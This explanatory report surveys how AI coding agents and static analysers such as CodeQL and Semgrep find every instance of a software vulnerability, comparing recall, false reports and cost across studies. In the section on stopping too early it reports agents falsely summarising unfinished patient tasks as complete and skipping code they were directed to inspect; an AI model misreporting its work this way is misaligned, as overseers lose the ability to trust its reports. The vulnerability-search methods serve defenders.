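The agents' scores may be somewhat inflated, because all the vulnerabilities were public and might have appeared in the models' training data. Li and colleagues read the agents' sessions and saw no sign that the agents relied on such knowledge, but a model can benefit from it without this showing in the session. The scores may also understate what current agents can do, because both companies have since released stronger models.

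### The function that neither agent noticed

BugStone's known misses were errors of judgement, since the test gave the model the right code. The agents usually failed earlier, when they had to find the code themselves. Li and colleagues attribute 40 of Codex's 44 misses in C and C++, and 40 of Claude Code's 45, to two causes. Either the agent did not recognise that one of the project's own functions was relevant, or it knew the function but never examined the place that called it.

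One missed leak involves `nlmsg_new`, a Linux function that reserves memory for a message. The faulty code calls it, runs into an error, and returns without releasing the message. Both agents opened the right file and searched it for functions that reserve memory. But the file has more than 17,000 lines, and neither agent picked out `nlmsg_new`, whose name doesn't contain the usual hint, "alloc". Since the agents didn't know the function reserves memory, they had no reason to check whether its callers release that memory. They would miss every other leak that involves `nlmsg_new` for the same reason.

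The agents also tended to miss vulnerabilities in longer files. File length had little effect on IRIS and INFERROI because they use conventional analysis to reduce the code to a compact map before reasoning about it.

A few misses came from bad judgement. In the image-editing program ImageMagick, a function reserves memory on line 2770 and may return early on line 2785 without releasing it. Claude Code classified this as safe because line 2831 releases the memory, but the function never reaches that line if it returns early. Llama 4 made the same kind of mistake in Wu and colleagues' test when it did not check every path through a function.

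### What a complete list of functions changes

If unrecognised functions cause most of the misses, telling the agents about those functions should prevent those misses. Li and colleagues tried this on the 50 memory leaks. They gave four of the tools a complete list of each project's functions for reserving and releasing memory, and changed nothing else.

| Tool | Leaks found without the list | Leaks found with the list |
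|---|---|---|
| Codex | 34 (68%) | 45 (90%) |
| Claude Code | 40 (80%) | 48 (96%) |
| CodeQL | 3 (6%) | 28 (56%) |
| RepoAudit | 0 (0%) | 24 (48%) |

The list eliminated 11 of Codex's 16 misses and 8 of Claude Code's 10. A modest rise in recall can greatly improve the chance of finding every instance. If misses were independent, a search for 20 leaks would find all of them about 1% of the time at 80% recall and about 44% of the time at 96%.

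CodeQL gained the most but still found fewer leaks with the list than Codex found without it. CodeQL's ready-made queries mainly follow memory that a function keeps in a local variable. When the code stores the memory in a larger structure, the queries treat some other part of the program as responsible for releasing it. RepoAudit still missed some leaks, mostly because the model's descriptions of paths through the code were incomplete or the next step of the procedure couldn't read them.

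These results come from one run per tool on 50 leaks. Claude Code found 48 of the 50, which is consistent with a true recall of about 87% to 99%. The experiment covered only memory leaks, for which two short lists of functions contain most of the information the agent needs. Such lists may be harder to write for cross-site scripting, because untrusted data can enter a program in many ways.

A defender would also have to compile the list, and if `nlmsg_new` were missing from it, the list would not help the agent. Compiling it is also a search for every instance, but a much smaller one, since a project has fewer functions than calls. A program can list all the functions, and a model can then describe what each one does. IRIS does roughly this, and Li and colleagues credit it with more complete lists than LLMDFA, which uses a model to infer the relevant functions from a few examples. The inferred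 functions tended to resemble the examples, and 38 of the 39 vulnerabilities that LLMDFA missed involved functions it had inferred incorrectly. IRIS's lists also contain errors, such as marking Java's `Map.put()`, which only stores a value in a table, as a dangerous operation.

### False reports on current code

Li and colleagues also ran the tools on 24 current projects and modules, including parts of Linux. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities these contain, so the researchers could estimate only the share of reports that were wrong. They assessed 6,442 reports, taking at most 300 per tool and project.

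| Tool | C/C++: reports per project | C/C++: false discovery rate | Java: reports per project | Java: false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2.4 | 9% | 1.5 | 32% |
| Claude Code | 6.0 | 74% | 5.1 | 82% |
| CodeQL | 753 | 86% | 6.7 | 77% |
| RepoAudit | 50 | 95% | – | – |
| KNighter | 30 | 96% | – | – |
| IRIS | – | – | 22 | 79% |
| INFERROI | – | – | 356 | 96% |

35 of Codex's 44 reports were right, compared with 28 of Claude Code's 131. Codex ran about 32 commands per report and Claude Code about 21, which suggests that Codex checked more before reporting a flaw.

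Codex also judged which reports were correct, including its own. People checked 621 of its verdicts and agreed with 94% of them. They sampled up to five correct and five incorrect reports per tool and repository, which should have included most of Codex's own 44 reports. This makes it less likely that Codex's good score comes from lenient self-grading, though the 94% is an average over all the tools.

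To find out why reports were wrong, two of the researchers read 355 false reports and defined a set of causes. This took more than 150 hours, or about 25 minutes per report. Codex then sorted all 5,896 false reports by cause, and people agreed with 88% of the 425 classifications they checked.

In 63% of the false reports, the tool had misunderstood what a piece of code was. For example, one tool mistook an ordinary variable named `new` for newly allocated memory. In another 15%, the tool had failed to account for what other functions do. Claude Code reported a leak in a Linux function that returns without releasing memory, but the function's caller releases it.

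Project conventions can also produce many false reports. CodeQL made 6,345 reports on the multimedia program GPAC, and 4,827 of them concerned calls whose results the code never checks. GPAC's developers leave out the check on purpose because these functions never return NULL when programmers use them as the project intends.

Codex's low false discovery rate is convenient for people reading its reports, but it isn't evidence that Codex found every instance of a flaw. The 24 projects contain about 25 million lines of code, and Codex ran 1,415 commands, or about one for every 18,000 lines. It took in about two million tokens (short pieces of text) per project. At about ten tokens per line, that is at most 200,000 lines of an average project's one million, and fewer if any text was repeated. Its text searches may have covered the rest, but only for the search terms it chose.

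This also explains why the agents were cheap. Codex averaged $5.38 and 15 minutes per project, and Claude Code averaged $9.67 and 13 minutes. RepoAudit, which follows paths through the code systematically, cost $85 and took more than three hours with GPT-5.4, and running it on one project with an older Claude model cost $1,248. CodeQL took 21 minutes on average and had no model fees. A defender could afford to have an agent read far more than these did, but would have to find a way to keep it reading.

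### Stopping too early

Agents skip code even when someone tells them where to look. *Antaeus* (2026) presents a system that looks for logic flaws by examining every function under consideration. With Claude Opus 4.7, the system found 20 of 35 known vulnerabilities, while the best alternative found 13. Agents given the same ranking of functions still inspected only those they prioritized. Their results also varied more between runs. On average, a vulnerability that an agent found at least once turned up in under 60% of its three runs, compared with more than 85% for the system.

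An agent's statement that it has finished is weak evidence that it has. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long administrative tasks for patients. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent stopped with required work still open, and 21% because it reached the limit on its actions. Of the final summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete, 32% came from runs that had not met every requirement. These tasks are very different from code search, but the agent faces a similar decision about when to stop.

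A model may also stop too soon when a file contains several flaws. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had a language model plant one, three, five or nine flaws of different types in ordinary source files, then asked five models to name every type present. The table shows results in C for Llama 3.3 70B, the best model overall.

| Flaws planted in the file | Recall | Average number found | Files with a complete and correct answer |
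|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 0.9 | 94% |
| 3 | 62% | 1.9 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% | 2.7 | 16% |
| 9 | 46% | 4.2 | 5% |

The model named more flaws when there were more to find, but its lists grew much more slowly than the number of flaws. Pushkar and colleagues describe this as "giving up" after a few finds, which isn't quite right because the lists did keep growing. If the model had found each of nine flaws independently, and as reliably as it found a single one, about 60% of its lists would have been complete.

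There are good reasons to doubt these numbers, though. The models were small and already old at the time. The scoring assumed that every requested flaw was in the file, so if the planting model sometimes added only six of nine, recall would fall even if the tested model found all six. Precision was 100% in most rows of the results, which is hard to believe because code taken from GitHub has flaws of its own and models usually raise some false alarms. The dataset has 40,000 files according to the abstract but roughly 16,000 according to the description of the method. Mistral's results are identical in Python and C to the last decimal place, which looks like a copying error. In Python, Llama's recall actually rose, from 51% with one flaw to 59% with nine.

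The models also only had to name types of flaw, so nine instances of the same flaw would have counted as one. The experiment is at most weak evidence of how well models list every instance.

Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *PROBE*, which tests newer models on real bugs. They took 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects as they stood on January 1, 2025, and identified 2,457 bugs in them that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. When asked to audit each project in a single session, Claude Sonnet 5 reported 86 bugs in total and GPT-5.6 Luna reported 65. Each model found less than 1% of the bugs that the maintainers later fixed.

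The researchers then divided the projects into 740 groups of files and gave each group its own session, with background on the project and fuller instructions. Sonnet 5 made 3,472 reports and its recall rose to 7.9%, while Luna made 2,774 and its recall rose to 7.6%. Most of the gain came from dividing the work, since recall already reached 5.3% for Sonnet 5 and 5.8% for Luna when the prompt for each group only listed its files. In the single session, each model had stopped before making thousands of reports it could have made.

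Many of these extra reports were real bugs. Paina and colleagues had a panel of other models check a sample of reports from nine models, and the panel confirmed 84% of those that matched none of the maintainers' fixes. The rate was lower for some models, including Sonnet 5. A person graded 180 of the reports and agreed with the panel on 93% of those where both reached a verdict.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest recall of any model, 20.8%, at a cost of $1,185. Recall was low partly because the test covers every kind of bug, including ones that people notice only by running the software in a particular environment or looking at what it displays. An agent searching for one well-defined flaw should do much better. Many small sessions would probably still work better than one large session for that search, because they make the agent look at everything.

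Repeating the search also helps, within limits. On average, only 57% of the reports from one Luna run appeared in another, and combining five runs of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 raised recall from 16% to 27%. But different models tend to miss the same bugs. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a bug that Luna found in all nine of its runs, and a 5% chance of finding one that Luna never found.

### Why listing is harder than judging

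A model that can recognise each member of a set may still fail to list them all. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested this with simple rules such as "contains a double letter". The model was given 15 words and either judged them one at a time or listed all those that fitted the rule. Qwen2.5 72B, an older model, scored 0.77 for judging and 0.48 for listing, on a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Most errors in its lists were omissions.

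When GPT-5.1 reasoned before answering, the gap between the two tasks shrank from 0.26 to 0.01. Current agents also reason before answering, so they probably have little trouble with short lists and simple rules. Even the older models showed no gap when they wrote the rule as a small program instead of listing the words themselves. But many flaw patterns are harder to state that exactly, and a repository is far longer than 15 words.

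Omissions are also hard to catch afterwards. When Chen and colleagues had models review lists with planted errors, the models noticed wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can check each listed item directly but has to repeat the search to find a missing one. Asking a second agent to read the first agent's report therefore works well for removing false alarms but poorly for finding missed instances.

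### How much to tell the agent

GitHub Security Lab, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software, also divides its audits into small tasks. The team's Peter Stöckli told Zorz (2026), in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, that the agent starts by listing the project's components, the points where data or requests enter, and the actions available to users. For most of these, it also notes what the developers intended. A library may be meant to run commands, so a function that runs them is a vulnerability only if that is an unintended side effect.

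The team began with flaws in login and permission checks, partly because language models are good at noticing inconsistencies. If a program checks permissions at most of its web addresses but not at one similar address, the others show what the missing check should look like. *How we found 24 Android vulnerabilities* (Stubbings, 2026) credits the same open-source agent with finding those 24 vulnerabilities by running targeted series of tasks.

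Earlier models needed more prompting for the same task, but Stöckli said it is now possible to "overprompt" a model and limit its creativity. The team tests prompts against each other and drops any instruction that has no visible benefit. The best way to divide the work also varies by model.

This is compatible with the experiment with complete lists of functions, because a list gives the agent facts about the project that it would otherwise have to discover, whereas Stöckli meant directions for how to work. RepoAudit's poor results with the same model as Codex also suggest that a rigid procedure can limit a capable model. But directions aren't always harmful. Paina and colleagues got better results from both models with their fuller prompt than with the minimal one, although the fuller prompt also included more facts about the project.

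A researcher at GitHub checks every report before it goes to a project's maintainers, and Stöckli said that 95% of the reported flaws get fixed. That is strong evidence of precision, but it doesn't show how many flaws the audits miss. A team that judges a prompt only by the reports it produces has the same problem. It wouldn't notice a collapse in recall like the one Wu and colleagues caused by removing a single sentence, so it also needs to test each version of the prompt on code where it already knows the instances.

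## Turning the flaw into a query that a program runs

Most of the misses in Li and colleagues' test came from code that the agents never examined or functions they didn't recognise. A query is a precise description of a flaw. A program compares it with all the code it has, however long the files are, so the model no longer chooses what to examine. The hard part is then writing the description, because the program finds only what the query describes.

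### How CodeQL works

CodeQL, which GitHub develops, first turns a program's source code into a database. GitHub's *About CodeQL* explains that the database for a Java program has one table with a row for every expression and another with a row for every statement. The database also records connections between these parts, such as which statements can run after which and where each value goes next. A query searches this database for code such as calls to a particular function that ignore its result.

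For compiled languages such as C++, CodeQL fills the database by monitoring the build, the process that turns source code into a working program. Each time the compiler processes a file, CodeQL copies the file and records what it contains. If the build skips a file, for example because the chosen settings leave out the driver it belongs to, the file never enters the database and no query can find a flaw in it. Each database also covers only one language and captures the code at a single point in time.

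In many security flaws, data reaches a place where it can do harm. A query for such a flaw specifies the *source*, where the data enters the program, and the *sink*, where it can do harm. CodeQL then looks for paths from the source to the sink.

GitHub's *Analyzing data flow in C and C++* gives an example with two standard functions. `getenv` reads an environment variable, a setting that a program receives from outside, and `fopen` opens a file. If a program uses the variable's value as a file name, anyone who controls the variable can choose which file the program opens. The query defines the source as the result of any call to `getenv`, and the sink as the file name in any call to `fopen`. CodeQL follows the value through assignments and function calls, and reports every `fopen` call that the value can reach. Whoever writes the query doesn't need to anticipate the route, which may pass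 through several functions and files.

The author does need to anticipate other functions that open files and other kinds of outside input, such as command-line arguments, which this query ignores. The query also follows a value only while it stays the same, so it stops if the program puts a folder name in front of the value. A query can avoid this by using *taint tracking*, which also follows data that the program has altered. Even a correct match may not be a flaw, since some programs are supposed to open the file that the user names.

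A query can also include *barriers*, which end a path where the code has made the data safe. Another of GitHub's example queries follows a number from the network to a place where the program uses it as a position in an array. A number that is too large would make the program read or write outside the array, so the query treats a bounds check as a barrier. But it accepts as a bounds check almost any condition that mentions the variable and controls whether the program reaches that place, so it would not report a program that compares the number with the wrong limit.

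### Matching the shape of the code

Semgrep, another static analysis tool, searches code for patterns that look like code. Zheng, Toffalini and colleagues, in *Squeezing Juicy Variant Bugs Out of Modern Browsers*, give the example `$widget->SetOptionSelection($_);`. The words that begin with a dollar sign are blanks, so the pattern matches every call to `SetOptionSelection`, whatever the object and value.

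Semgrep needs no build, which saves a lot of time on large programs. Zheng and colleagues report that one full scan of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, takes more than 43 hours of processor time with tools that have to compile it. Semgrep can also match code in files that a build would skip.

The drawback is that many flaws have no fixed form in the code. A pattern can easily match a call to `getenv` written directly inside a call to `fopen`, but it won't match a program that calls `getenv` in one source file and passes the result to `fopen` in another. Semgrep can also trace some data flows, but CodeQL's database is designed for following values across a whole program.

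### What a query guarantees

A CodeQL query gives the same results each time it runs on the same database with the same version of CodeQL. It also returns every match for its description, no matter which file the match is in. An agent may miss matches, and its results may differ between runs.

However, the database may not contain everything needed to match an instance. CodeQL doesn't inspect the source code of a program's outside libraries, so someone has to describe what those libraries do. In an example from Tweag (2025), a test program passed data from a web request straight to `sarge`, a Python library that runs commands. CodeQL reported nothing because `sarge` wasn't on its list of supported libraries. According to GitHub's documentation, query authors also need to add steps to a query when data moves through pointers in ways that CodeQL doesn't follow by default.

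GitHub maintains descriptions for more than 360 popular Java library modules, but they are incomplete. *IRIS* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2024) describes a flaw in cron-utils, a library that reads schedules written as text. When the text was invalid, cron-utils put it into an error message and passed the message to a function that can run code embedded in it. CodeQL missed this because nobody had listed that function as a sink. It would have missed the same mistake in every other program that used the function, even if the search were repeated.

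A search can be repeatable without being thorough. In *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, Gnieciak and Szandala (2025) compared three language models with CodeQL and two other rule-based tools on ten tiny C# projects containing 63 vulnerabilities. On a combined measure of precision and recall, the models scored 0.75 to 0.80 and the rule-based tools 0.26 to 0.55, mainly because the models had higher recall. Gnieciak and Szandala still recommend keeping the rule-based tools for "high-assurance verification", partly because their output is less noisy. That makes sense for confirming a reported flaw, but a clean result from a tool with low recall gives little assurance that the code is free of vulnerabilities.

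### When a model writes the query

Writing a good CodeQL query takes expertise that most developers lack, so researchers have tried having models write the queries. Models often get the query language wrong because it is rare. *Automated Static Vulnerability Detection via a Holistic Neuro-symbolic Approach* (2025) found that GPT-4o often wrote queries that failed to run and made the task easier by giving models a reduced version of the language.

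*DNA* (2026), from the German research centre CISPA, describes a system that repairs such queries instead. The model receives the public description of a vulnerability and its patch, and writes a CodeQL query to find variants. Its typical mistake is to use names that don't exist in CodeQL's libraries. An ordinary program corrects the most frequent of these errors. For the rest, the model gets error messages from CodeQL's tools and relevant pages from the right version of the CodeQL documentation, then tries again.

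The test used 11 known vulnerabilities in open-source projects, including the media player VLC and React, a toolkit for building websites. Of 54 runs without human help, 44.4% produced a query that compiled, compared with 12.0% when the researchers simply asked a model for one. C and C++ projects that rely heavily on macros remained difficult. In a case study of React2Shell, a critical flaw in React's server software, the query narrowed the search to a small set of places. One was a previously unknown candidate flaw, which was confirmed as technically valid after the researchers reported it to the project.

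The compilation rate shows only how often CodeQL could run the query. A query that compiles may still fail to find the flaw it came from. *QLCoder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets two further conditions. The query must report a path through the faulty code in the old version, and must not report such a path once developers have fixed the code. The second condition rules out a query that flags every use of a function.

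QLCoder is built on Claude Code and used Claude Sonnet 4. The model can look up documentation and check the query's syntax while writing it. Another program then runs the query on both versions of the project and returns the results, and the model gets up to ten attempts. On 176 vulnerabilities in 111 Java projects, every final query compiled, but only 94 (53.4%) met both conditions. Each query took about an hour and cost $2.90 on average.

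Wang and colleagues also tested 20 of the vulnerabilities without the lookup tools, so the model had only the feedback from each attempt.

| | Finds the original flaw | Also silent on the fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| QLCoder | 80% | 55% |
| Claude Code with feedback only | 55% | 10% |

Without the tools, most of the queries that found the flaw were too crude to tell it from the repaired code.

But neither condition tests whether a query finds other instances of the flaw. A query that matched only the exact lines of the original flaw would pass both. The study's precision score favours such queries, because it counts a reported path as correct only if it crosses the code that the patch changed. If a query found the original flaw and three genuine variants in the same project, the variants would count as false reports. The same problem affects the comparison with CodeQL's ready-made queries,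 which GitHub wrote for whole classes of flaw. They scored 0.07 on the combined measure, compared with 0.70 for QLCoder, which wrote each query from the fix used to test it.

There is much less evidence that these queries find further instances. Wang and colleagues mention one query that led them to two previously unknown bugs in two other projects. Newer models can probably write valid queries more often, but a higher success rate on this test wouldn't show that the queries were better at finding variants.

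### When a model labels the sources and sinks

When QLCoder's model could compile and run queries at any time, it did so too often and performed worse. *Less Is More* (2026) cites this as evidence for limiting the model's role, and contrasts QLCoder with IRIS, in which the model writes no queries. It adds that none of the systems it reviews had been tested in a controlled comparison of different levels of model involvement.

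IRIS uses a fixed CodeQL query for each type of flaw and has the model fill in the sources and sinks. CodeQL lists the library functions that the project calls and the project's own public functions, and the model labels those that could be sources or sinks for that type of flaw. CodeQL then finds every path from a source to a sink, and the model reads the code along each path to judge whether the flaw is real. For cron-utils, CodeQL found eight paths using the model's labels. The model rejected five of them and kept the real flaw.

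Li, Dutta and Naik tested this on 120 known vulnerabilities of four types, each in a different Java project. IRIS with GPT-4 found 55, and CodeQL's own queries found 27. The average false discovery rate was 85% for IRIS and 90% for CodeQL. Both rates are too high because they count real flaws as false if they weren't listed. The researchers manually reviewed 50 of IRIS's reports and judged that 27 showed a potential way in for attackers.

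CodeQL needs both the source and the sink of a path to be labeled, so one missing label can hide a flaw even if the other is right. The search found 55 vulnerabilities when GPT-4 labeled both, 36 with GPT-4's sources and CodeQL's sinks, and 24 with CodeQL's sources and GPT-4's sinks.

A single labelling error can also cause many misses. GPT-4 recognised 87% of the sinks on CodeQL's own list, and IRIS misses every instance that ends at a sink GPT-4 overlooked. Labelling that function as a sink recovers all of those instances at once.

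### When a model writes a checker from a patch

In *KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a checker for the Clang Static Analyzer, which examines C and C++ code by simulating the paths a program can take. The model receives a patch and the whole function the patch changed, describes the flaw pattern, plans how to detect it, and then writes the checker. If the checker doesn't compile, the model uses the error messages to repair it.

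KNighter runs the finished checker on the files from before and after the patch. The checker is "valid" if it makes fewer than 50 reports on the patched version, and fewer than it made on the original. A valid checker then scans the whole Linux kernel. If it makes 20 or more reports, a model reads five of them. If more than one looks wrong, a model revises the checker, up to three times.

KNighter produced 39 valid checkers from 61 patches covering ten types of flaw, at about 24 cents per patch with OpenAI's o3-mini. Compilation was less of an obstacle for KNighter than for DNA, perhaps because models are trained on far more C++ than CodeQL. Of 273 failed attempts, 65 didn't compile, while 207 ran but couldn't distinguish the faulty code from the patched code. In 173 of those 207, the checker found nothing wrong with either version. One common cause was that the compiler had replaced calls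 to standard functions such as `memset` with the instructions inside them, so a checker that searched for those calls found none.

After revision, 37 checkers passed the limits on false reports. Of these, 16 reported no bugs in the kernel. Either no instances remained or the checkers were too narrow, and KNighter's tests can't show which. A model classified 90 reports from the other 21 checkers as bugs, and people confirmed 61 of them, a false discovery rate of 32%. Including results from another 100 patches for missing null-pointer checks, the project has found 92 new bugs. Developers confirmed 77 of them, and 16 received identifiers in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. On average, the bugs had been in the kernel for 4.3 years.

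Yang and colleagues chose narrow patterns on purpose. One patch added a missing check after `devm_kzalloc`, a function that reserves memory for a driver. The resulting checker covers only that function, because a checker for every function that can fail is much harder to write correctly. The narrow checker found three new bugs. KNighter scored zero in Li and colleagues' test partly because its checkers are this narrow.

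The revisions may narrow the checkers further. KNighter accepts a revised checker if it no longer makes the false reports and still catches the original bug. If the revision also stops the checker from catching other instances, the procedure does not detect this.

### When a model sorts the reports

IRIS and KNighter both use a model to discard false reports. A model can do the same for any static analyser, but how well it works depends on the model. *With a Little Help from My LLM Friends* (2025) tested several models on sorting Semgrep's reports on Java programs. Some made the results less accurate than Semgrep's alone, though each new model improved on the last. In the IRIS test, sorting helped with GPT-4 but made results worse with smaller models, which tended to label everything vulnerable.

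Sorting can't recover an instance that the analyser failed to report, and it may discard a real one. Yang and colleagues checked for wrongly discarded bugs using 79 of KNighter's reports, seven of which were real bugs. The model kept all seven and rejected 50 of the 72 false reports. With only seven real bugs, however, the result is also consistent with a model that discards up to a third of real bugs.

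Sorting can still raise recall indirectly. A team that has to read every report itself will want a narrow query, and may leave out a function that produces too many false reports. If a model reads the reports first, the team can use a much broader query.

### When analysts write the rules

In GRAPE, people write the query themselves, following a set procedure. Zheng and colleagues, who developed the method, first studied 252 reports of memory errors in Chromium from October 2023 to October 2024 and found that 32 were variants of known bugs. They sorted these variants by what each shared with the original bug.

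| What the variant shares with the original | Known variants |
|---|---|
| Copied lines of code | 2 |
| The same operation in a related class or function | 11 |
| A call to the same risky function | 13 |
| A longer chain of calls that leads to the same problem | 9 |

Some variants belong in more than one row.

To write a rule, the analyst reads a bug report and identifies the context, assumption, violation and abuse. In a bug from Chromium's PDF viewer, the *context* is a function that saves the state of a list box. The programmer's *assumption* is that the list box will exist for as long as the function runs. The *violation* is a call to `SetOptionSelection`, which can start a script in the document that destroys the list box. The *abuse* is the next line, which uses the list box anyway.

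The analyst can combine these elements into different searches. Searching for the violation and the abuse together finds copies of the bug. Searching for the violation alone finds every place that makes the risky call, and searching for the context finds similar functions, such as the one for check boxes. The analyst can also search for calls to the function that contains the violation, since its callers may also use the list box after it is destroyed.

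The bug depends on JavaScript destroying an object that belongs to C++ code, and a CodeQL database covers only one language. GRAPE doesn't need to trace the path between the two languages, because the analyst has already stated that the call can destroy the object. A first-year PhD student wrote a rule this way in about five minutes.

GRAPE runs the rules with an extended version of Semgrep. It scanned all of Chromium, 46 million lines, in 12 minutes on a desktop computer. The project found 24 new bugs, three of them in Microsoft's VS Code and Azure Data Studio. Google paid $17,500 in rewards. The Chromium bugs received four CVE identifiers, and one of the Microsoft bugs received a fifth.

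Some of these bugs were in code that people had recently searched. After an arithmetic error in Chromium's graphics code was reported in August 2024, developers and outside researchers spent a month looking for variants. They found several serious ones, all in closely related classes. Four months later, GRAPE found another variant further along the call chain, where the code guarded a multiplication against overflow but not the addition before it.

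Of GRAPE's 49 reports on Chromium, 23 were false, and rejecting them took two hours. Searching for violations without requiring an abuse would have produced 194 reports, including the same 26 correct ones. To check for missed variants, Zheng and colleagues tested whether their rules found the variants already in Chromium's bug tracker, and report that they did. They had designed the method by studying bugs from the same tracker, which weakens this evidence.

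Trail of Bits' instructions for Claude Code describe another way to widen a rule. The agent starts with a pattern that matches only the known instance. If that pattern finds nothing, the agent has misunderstood the bug. It then makes one element more general at a time and reads all the new matches after each change, so it can tell which change added false matches. It stops when more than half the matches are false.

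That limit saves reading time, but it is too strict for someone who wants every instance. GRAPE's rule for interface objects that disappear unexpectedly produced 27 reports, of which 20 were false and seven were real bugs.

### Choosing between a query and a model's reading

Some flaws involve the same text in the code wherever they occur. One flaw in VS Code came from keeping a sensitive file in a temporary folder that other users of the computer could reach. Zheng and colleagues searched the code for the function that returns this folder and found that VS Code also briefly stored a private key there. A plain text search lists every candidate for a flaw like this if they all use the function's name.

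A query works less well when the flaw depends on what the surrounding code is meant to do. Of the 29 false reports that Yang and colleagues examined, 18 came from checkers that had the right pattern but mishandled its conditions, for example by overlooking an earlier check on a pointer. Whoever writes the query can add each such case, but programmers keep writing checks in new ways. A model can usually recognise a check written in a form it hasn't seen before. Queries are even less suited to finding flaws in permission rules, because the code may not show who is supposed to have access.

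The size of a codebase used to be a strong argument for using queries. The name `devm_kzalloc` appears more than 7,000 times in the Linux kernel, and in March 2025 Yang and colleagues considered it too expensive to have a model read all those places. Seven months later, Wu and colleagues published a search of the kernel in which a cheap model judged about 20 times as many places. Cost now matters less than whether the model receives every place it should judge. A query ensures this by listing the places, whereas an agent that chooses its own files may miss some.

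For many flaws, it is therefore best to have a broad query list candidates and a model judge each one, as in BugStone. The query should include anything that might be an instance, because the model can reject false candidates but can't recover instances that the query misses. Ready-made queries are a poor substitute for one written for the flaw. In Li and colleagues' test, CodeQL's own queries found at most three path-traversal vulnerabilities that no other tool found.

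A query is also worth writing if the search has to be repeated. Running it again takes only computer time, whereas having a model reread the code costs money and may give different answers. A team can run the query after every code change, and GitHub lets users run one across a thousand public projects. During GRAPE's evaluation, one of its rules found a vulnerability that developers had just added to a newer version of Chromium.

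## Checking how many instances were missed

Measuring recall requires the true number of instances, which nobody knows for a real program. The tests above measured recall against lists of known flaws, but a defender looking for unknown instances has no such list.

The lists of known bugs used to measure recall contain errors. When Paina and colleagues checked 100 of the 2,457 bugs in their PROBE test by hand, they rejected 12. A model reviewing the same 100 rejected 17, but only six of those were among the researchers' 12, so the researchers kept all the bugs. Wrong entries make recall look lower than it is, because no search can find a bug that isn't there. Missing entries can make recall look higher or lower than it is, because the unlisted bugs may be harder or easier to find than the listed ones.

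The researchers also tried to estimate how many bugs their list was missing. They fitted three standard curves to the timing of the maintainers' fixes and projected how many more of the original bugs would be fixed later. To test this method, they fitted each curve to the first half of the fixes and predicted the number of bugs in the second half, which actually contained 1,049.

| Curve | Predicted bugs in second half | Fixed within 10 years | Fixed eventually |
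|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 928 | 7,197 | 13,030 |
| Weibull | 957 | 7,471 | 15,089 |
| Lognormal | 1,008 | 9,389 | 747,859 |

All three curves predicted within 12% of the truth, but their eventual totals differ by a factor of more than 50. The curve that predicted best gives the least plausible total, about two bugs for every three lines of code. Paina and colleagues add that a curve with no further fixes would fit equally well. They conclude that their data put no upper limit on the number of bugs.

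### Running the same search again

An easy check is to repeat the search and see whether it finds anything new. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had Claude models scan ten small JavaScript web applications, five times each with the same prompt. They work for Snyk, a security company that sells a static analyser called Snyk Code. Their reference list was the 44 flaws that Snyk Code reported in these applications.

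When a model found an item on the list, it usually found it in all five runs (134 of 158 findings). The models' other reports were much less consistent. Of these 161 reports, 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 in only one.

The table breaks this down by model and by how much effort the model put into reasoning.

| Model and effort | Recall against Snyk Code's list | Listed flaws found in all five runs | Other reports seen in only one run |
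|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, medium | 68% | 25 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Opus 4.6, high | 68% | 25 of 26 | 1 of 6 |
| Opus 4.7, max | 71% | 26 of 35 | 17 of 36 |
| Sonnet 4.6, medium | 81% | 29 of 36 | 37 of 60 |
| Sonnet 4.6, high | 81% | 29 of 36 | 25 of 54 |

The most repeatable settings had the lowest recall. Opus 4.6 at medium effort found the same 25 listed flaws in every run and never found any of the others. Someone who ran it five times would have seen no sign that it was missing anything. (25 of 44 is 57%, so the reported 68% is presumably an average over the ten applications.)

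The figure of 134 out of 158 leaves out every flaw that all five runs missed. Five settings and 44 listed flaws make 220 possible matches, so it seems that no run made 62 of them, and only some runs made another 24. Repeating a search can recover only those 24.

In the largest application, which has about 380 lines of JavaScript, Opus 4.6 at high effort gave the same results in all five runs and missed every listed path-traversal flaw each time. The application handles file attachments in several places, and the same risky step recurs in them. Tal and colleagues write that the model found some representative issues but failed to list the repeats, which variant analysis requires. Their scoring may understate this problem, because a model got credit for naming the right type of flaw whether or not it gave the right place.

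A report can also be wrong even when every run repeats it. One application contains a function called `dbQuery` that never contacts a database and only prints its input and returns an empty list. All 25 model runs still reported that it had an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker alter a database command. In another application, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that Snyk Code had missed and that is probably real. The scoring treated both reports as unmatched.

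Snyk Code scored 100% because it was checked against its own list, as Snyk (2026) acknowledges. The company still has an interest in its conclusion that customers should combine a model with a static analyser. Results depend heavily on which list is used. When Li and colleagues used published datasets instead, Claude Code found far more of the path-traversal flaws than CodeQL did.

Other tests also show that a model can miss the same flaw every time. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes an experiment in which the security company Vidoc tested models on a known bug in the OpenBSD operating system. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the bug in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Three more runs of GPT-5.4 would probably have missed it too, adding only false confidence that the bug wasn't there.

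Changing what the model reads can help more than repeating the search. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, describes a flaw that leading models found only some of the time. One autonomous agent still had not found it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. A model running on a local computer found it every time because a simple program fed it the repository file by file. Almost every model recognised the flaw once it reached the right file.

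Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports a similar jump for the open-source model Qwen 3.6-plus. The model identified the faulty function in one of eight attempts when it had more code to search. When given only that function, it matched the best models' performance in six of eight attempts.

### Comparing different models

Searching with several models is a stronger check than running one model repeatedly, because a second model may find instances that the first keeps missing. In November 2026, Echo published a comparison of Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. All three searched the same three open-source projects for vulnerabilities, using the same search framework and validation process.

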